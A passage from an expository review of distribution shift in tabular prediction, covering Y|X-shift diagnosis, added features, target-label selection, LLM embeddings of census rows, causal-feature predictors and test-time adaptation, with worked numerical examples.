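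Applying DISDE to TabReD would be a natural next step, but some columns would make the results hard to interpret. The Moscow housing data includes national economic indicators at the time of each sale. If their values in the later period never occurred in the earlier one, the two periods hardly overlap, and DISDE would count most of the extra error as X shift, even if an identical flat now sold for a different price. Without the indicators, the effect of the economy would appear as a Y|X shift. An analyst would need to report results both with and without them, preferably for several tasks and for periods with and without a recession.

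## Experiments with added features and target data

A robust objective or a better type of model is still limited to the columns and source rows a developer already has. If a missing column causes the performance loss, as in the fluency example, neither can supply the missing information. Several groups have therefore changed the data by adding columns, using labelled rows from the target, or removing columns whose relation to the outcome might not hold elsewhere.

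### Finding the people whose outcomes differ

DISDE estimates how much of a loss is due to Y|X shift, but it doesn't identify the people affected. Liu and colleagues designed a search for them, which has four steps:

1. A domain classifier learns to tell source rows from target rows, and the analyst uses its output to weight both samples to the shared distribution.
2. One XGBoost model learns from the weighted source rows and another from the weighted target rows.
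3. The analyst measures how far apart the two models' predictions are for each row.
4. A shallow decision tree learns to predict that distance. Any branch where it exceeds a chosen threshold is a region of strong Y|X shift.

In the fluency example, the source model would give graduates a 66% chance of high earnings and the target model would give them 42%, a difference of 24 percentage points. If the two models gave everyone else 20% and 18%, the tree would split on the degree column and report graduates as the region.

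Liu and colleagues ran the search with 20,000 workers from California and 4,000 from Puerto Rico. With XGBoost, the region consisted of college-educated women aged 31 or over who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education. The boundaries depend partly on the models. With neural networks instead, the region was again educated women with long working hours, but they were 39 or over and could have any occupation.

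The search's findings may also depend on the income threshold. If every job in Puerto Rico paid 40% less than in California, a manager who earns $70,000 in California would earn $42,000 in Puerto Rico, which is below the $50,000 threshold. A shop assistant would earn $18,000 instead of $30,000, which is below the threshold in both places. The search would single out managers even though pay differed by the same percentage in both jobs.

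### Adding English proficiency

Liu and colleagues noticed that many jobs in the region depend on communication, and that most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. They therefore added a column for English proficiency from the underlying survey. XGBoost's accuracy loss in Puerto Rico fell from 10.3 points to 2.1, though the accuracies in the published chart imply slightly smaller losses of 9.6 and 1.8. Its accuracy hardly changed in California but rose from about 72% to about 80% in Puerto Rico, where all the other methods improved too.

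The new column removed most of the shift gap, a much larger gain than any robust objective achieved on that transfer with source data alone. But the improved model still has a large relative regret and makes nearly twice as many mistakes as a rule that answers "no" for everyone.

The experiment also doesn't prove that language caused the loss. The search identifies a group of people but doesn't show which column is missing, and the researchers chose English proficiency by judgement after examining the target. They describe the case study as a heuristic illustration, not a rigorous analysis. A column can also improve predictions without being a cause. Californians with poor English may earn less for several reasons, such as recent immigration. A model that learns this pattern will predict low incomes for most Puerto Ricans and usually be right, even if their pay is low because of the local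 economy. English proficiency would then mainly indicate where people live. Researchers could test this by comparing fluent and less fluent people with similar jobs within Puerto Rico.

When Liu and colleagues added the same column to the transfer from California to South Dakota, they found no significant improvement. The loss there probably has a different cause. A developer therefore can't assume that a column chosen for one target will help with another.

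### Collecting 250 rows from the region

The search can also guide the collection of new data. Liu and colleagues added 250 labelled rows from Puerto Rico to the Californian training data, drawn either at random or only from the region the search identified. They tested logistic regression, a neural network, random forests, LightGBM and XGBoost, and rows from the region improved target accuracy more than random ones did.

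A random sample of Puerto Rican workers includes many people for whom the Californian model is already right. If 8% of the workers were in the region where the model's predictions are least reliable, 250 random rows would include only about 20 people from that region. Sampling only within the region would provide 250.

However, the search needs labelled target rows. A developer who already had 4,000 could train on all of them and would have little reason to collect 250 more. The method would save effort only if it could find a useful region from a small first sample, which this experiment didn't test. Liu and colleagues also warn that concentrating data collection on particular groups can raise privacy and ethical concerns.

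### Choosing settings with target outcomes

Target labels can improve results even if no model trains on them. In the Puerto Rico transfer, Liu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing among the same trained configurations. Three used average accuracy, differences between groups or worst-group accuracy on Californian validation rows, and gave similar results. The fourth, which they call oracle validation, used accuracy on Puerto Rican validation rows and produced the gains for boosted trees and DRO mentioned earlier.

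Suppose one configuration has 82% accuracy in the source and 72% in the target, and another has 80% and 78%. Source validation selects the first and target validation selects the second, so the reported target accuracy differs by six points even though the training method is the same. If a study chose DRO's settings with target labels and XGBoost's without them, it could credit DRO with a gain that came entirely from the labels. A comparison of methods therefore has to give each one the same access to target data.

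In Puerto Rico, target validation may also favour configurations that simply predict high income less often. This would improve accuracy, but the developer would learn little from the labels beyond the local rate of high incomes.

On a validation set of 32 labelled rows, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 75% of the time has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points. The best score among 200 configurations will often be partly luck, so the developer needs separate target rows to measure the chosen model's accuracy.

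### Rows written as text

A language model may contain information about occupations, schooling and regional economies that a table doesn't record. Zeng, Liu and colleagues tried to use this information in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024). They wrote each census row as sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]", preceded by a description of the task. A language model converted the text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning. They then trained a small neural network to predict the outcome from those numbers, without changing the language model.

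Zeng and colleagues used the income, mobility and public coverage tasks. They paired each state and Puerto Rico, as a source, with each of the others as a target, for 2,550 pairs per task and 7,650 in all. Each network trained on 20,000 source rows. They chose every method's settings using 32 labelled target rows, and in some runs they also fine-tuned the network by training it briefly on another 32.

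The table shows how often the network with embeddings had the best macro F1, counting only pairs in which the best method led by more than one point. The other methods, including boosted trees, used the ordinary columns.

| Task | Best without fine-tuning | Best with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Mobility | 78% | 86% |
| Public coverage | 45% | 56% |

The first column of results is the fairer comparison, because every method had the same 32 target labels. The embeddings did very well on income and mobility but were less reliable on public coverage. In the second column, the network had 64 labels and the boosted trees still had 32.

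Zeng and colleagues also examined the 500 pairs in each task with the largest Y|X shifts. On public coverage, fine-tuning raised the network's average score by 5.4 points, from about 3.2 points behind XGBoost to 2.2 points ahead. The researchers identified these pairs by applying DISDE to XGBoost, which favours its rivals because it selects pairs on which XGBoost did especially badly. Over all 2,550 public coverage pairs, fine-tuning raised the network's score by only 1.2 points on average.

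In another test, the network had 64 target labels in both conditions. On mobility and public coverage, using half of them for fine-tuning was clearly better than using them all to choose settings, but on income it was hardly better. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can be a better use of target labels than choosing settings, but it doesn't show how boosted trees would do if they could also train on target rows.

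Collecting a balanced set of labels can require checking many more people than the set includes. The validation rows contained equal numbers of both outcomes, so an income model needed 16 high earners. In Puerto Rico, where 11% of workers earn above the threshold, a developer would have to check the incomes of about 145 people to find that many.

#### What an embedding can add

Two people with identical rows have identical embeddings, even if only one of them is fluent. If people with the same row have different chances of high earnings in different states, the Y|X shift remains. The embedding can still make the shift easier to learn from a few labels, because it places similar occupations close together. Fine-tuning that lowers the prediction for one kind of manager can also lower the predictions for related jobs. Zeng and colleagues offer a similar explanation as a conjecture.

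They also tried adding descriptions of each state's economy, taken from Wikipedia or written by GPT-4. These raised scores on some tasks and lowered them on others. A likely reason is that each network was trained on a single state, so the description was the same in every training row and the network couldn't learn how a different economy should change its predictions. Training on many states at once could let it learn this.

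### Predicting from causes alone

Instead of adding columns, a developer could keep only those that cause the outcome, because causes should work the same way everywhere, while other correlations may be local. In theory, a predictor based on all the direct causes is protected against any change in those causes, as long as the process producing the outcome stays the same.

Nastl and Hardt tested this idea in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* on 16 tasks, 14 of them from TableShift. They consulted earlier research and a medical practitioner to classify the columns. For the diabetes task, which has 25 columns, they defined these groups:

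- Four columns are causal, because they almost certainly affect diabetes and the reverse is hard to argue. They are education, former smoking, sex and marital status.
- Seventeen are arguably causal. This group includes the first four and adds columns such as obesity and exercise, which may both affect diabetes and change after a diagnosis.
- Six are anti-causal, meaning that diabetes affects them. Examples are high blood pressure and heart disease.

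In all 16 tasks, models that used every column had the best accuracy in both source and target, within the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal columns came second, and those that used only the causal columns came last. This ranking partly reflects how much information each set contains. In two intensive-care tasks, for example, the causal set has 5 of the 7,491 columns. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models with only causal columns did little more than predict the more common answer.

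Causal columns also had no advantage on the shift gap, which is a more direct test of stability. The gap was significantly smaller with all columns in seven tasks. The only clear exception was hospital mortality, where the causal model had a smaller gap because it predicted the same outcome for every patient. Adding anti-causal columns to the causal ones improved target accuracy in all five tasks that had them.

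#### Disagreement about the labels

To check whether they had misclassified some columns, Nastl and Hardt dropped or added single columns and tested 500 random subsets for each task. No subset was significantly better than the full table, except in the tutoring task, where target accuracy improved after they removed the column for the skill that a question tests, one of the clearest causes in the study. The random subsets are weaker evidence than they seem, however, because the 23 columns of the income task alone have more than eight million possible subsets, of which 500 is a tiny fraction.

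Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that many of the supposed causes, such as birthplace and race in the income task and age in the public coverage task, had the least stable relation to the outcome. For many columns classed as non-causal, that relation hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the columns were misclassified or that the tables omit common causes, and that a model with all columns performed best because it could use the stable ones.

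This measurement doesn't show whether a column is a cause. The theory predicts a stable outcome only given all the causes together. For example, age could affect insurance the same way in two places but correlate with it differently because older people's incomes differ between those places.

Machlanski and colleagues also built an artificial example in which causal columns do win:

$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf b^\top \mathbf r + \text{noise}.$$

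Here $x$ is the causal feature, $\mathbf r$ holds the other features, and $s$ is 1 in the source. Take a single extra feature, set both coefficients to 1, and let both features and the noise have a variance of 1. If $s$ is also 1 in the target, the mean squared error is 1 with both features and 2 with $x$ alone. If $s$ changes to −1, it is 5 with both features and still 2 with $x$ alone. (The extra feature does enter the equation for $y$, so "unstable" describes it better than "non-causal".)

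The example fits a condition that Salaudeen et al. (2024) propose in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. They argue that a benchmark is a useful test of causal methods when misleading correlations reverse or become much weaker in the target, and they show that source and target accuracy don't have a strong positive correlation on such benchmarks. By that standard, the WhyShift transfers with little correlation between source and target accuracy may test causal predictors better than most of TableShift.

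The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Like Nastl and Hardt, Machlanski and colleagues accept the theory but say that its assumptions fail in these datasets. The advice to use all columns still holds, at least for tasks like these.

#### Columns that stand in for a hidden cause

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute the result to hidden causes that affect both the columns and the outcome. A column that doesn't cause the outcome can help if it correlates with one of these hidden causes.

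Suppose the graduates' table still lacks fluency but records the language they speak at home, which indicates fluency correctly for 95% of people in both places. The column makes the two populations look much more alike:

| Graduates | High earners, source | High earners, target |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 42% |
| Home language suggests fluency | 70% | 66% |
| Home language suggests no fluency | 43% | 31% |

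The best predictions are now the same in both places, "above" for the second row and "below" for the third. The source model's accuracy in the target rises from 42% to 68%, close to the 70% it would reach with fluency itself. Adding home language could produce this improvement even if home language had no effect on pay, so an improvement from a new column isn't evidence that the column has a causal role.

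Reddy and colleagues also compared the three sets of columns on eight TableShift tasks. The table gives average accuracy in the target.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Plain neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

Every method did better with more than the strictly causal columns. The neural network and group DRO did slightly better without the least plausibly causal columns, though these figures are averages over five random settings, not results for tuned models. XGBoost made the best use of the full table.

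Their evidence that hidden causes produce these shifts is weaker. They estimate how much information the domain gives about the outcome once the features are known, and seven of the eight estimates are about 2. These estimates can't be right, because a yes-or-no outcome contains at most one bit of information.

#### Combining causal knowledge with a few labels

A developer who isn't sure which relations are stable can use target labels to find out. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer in a population whose skin tones differ from those in the training population. One symptom depends on skin tone, so the developer drops it. Another may or may not be reliable in both populations. This leaves two candidate models, one that uses only the causes of skin cancer and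 one that also uses the second symptom.

Kostin and colleagues proved for linear regression that the number of target labels needed to choose well is roughly

$$n_Q \approx \frac{\log(\text{number of candidates})}{\Delta},$$

up to a constant, where $\Delta$ is the difference in target error between the best candidate and the others. If the difference is five times smaller, the developer needs five times as many labels. With fewer, no method can reliably obtain the benefit of the better candidate. Large shifts tend to produce large differences, so causal knowledge is most useful there. Their procedure also discards any candidate that looks much worse than a model trained on the target labels alone, which protects the developer if every source model is bad.

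### Adapting without target outcomes

Outcomes in the target data can take years to arrive, as with loans, while the features are available at once. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model using the unlabelled rows it encounters in use. *When Normality Shifts* (2026) applies it to detecting anomalies in tables. The model labels new rows itself and learns from the labels it is most confident about, treating apparently normal and apparently anomalous rows separately. This is meant to let the model adapt to changes in what is normal without learning to accept anomalies.

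Ying, Gong and colleagues (*Distribution Shift Aware Neural Tabular Learning*, 2025) tested a feature transformation method that reweights training rows, averages several candidate transformations and uses normalization to bring the training and test distributions closer together. They report that it consistently outperformed earlier methods under a range of real shifts. Such results show that adaptation can help on particular datasets, but aligning the features can leave a Y|X shift in place, as it can with DANN and CORAL.

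*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) identifies unreliable self-supervision as a central difficulty for methods that adapt an existing model using only test data. In the fluency example, for instance, the source model predicts "above" for every graduate, so it would label all the target's graduates "above", although 58% of them earn less. Training on those labels would make the model more confident in its mistake.

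A better algorithm can't solve this problem in general. Two targets could have the same distribution of features, yet 66% of graduates could be high earners in one and 42% in the other. A method that sees only unlabelled rows has no basis for treating the two targets differently. If it predicts "above" for graduates, it is wrong for 58% of them in the second target, and if it predicts "below", it is wrong for 66% in the first.

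Unlabelled rows can reveal a Y|X shift if the developer knows enough about its form. In the earlier fever example, 80% of infected people and 10% of uninfected people have a fever everywhere. If 31% of people in a new place have a fever, the infection rate $\pi$ must satisfy

$$0.8\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi) = 0.31,$$

which gives 30%. The developer can then correct the chance of infection for a feverish patient from 0.47 to 0.77 without testing anyone. But if another illness caused the extra fevers and the infection rate was still 10%, the same calculation would also give 30%, and the correction would make the model worse. Kostin and colleagues note that some methods of this kind can even reverse the labels when their assumptions fail. A small sample of target outcomes would expose the error.
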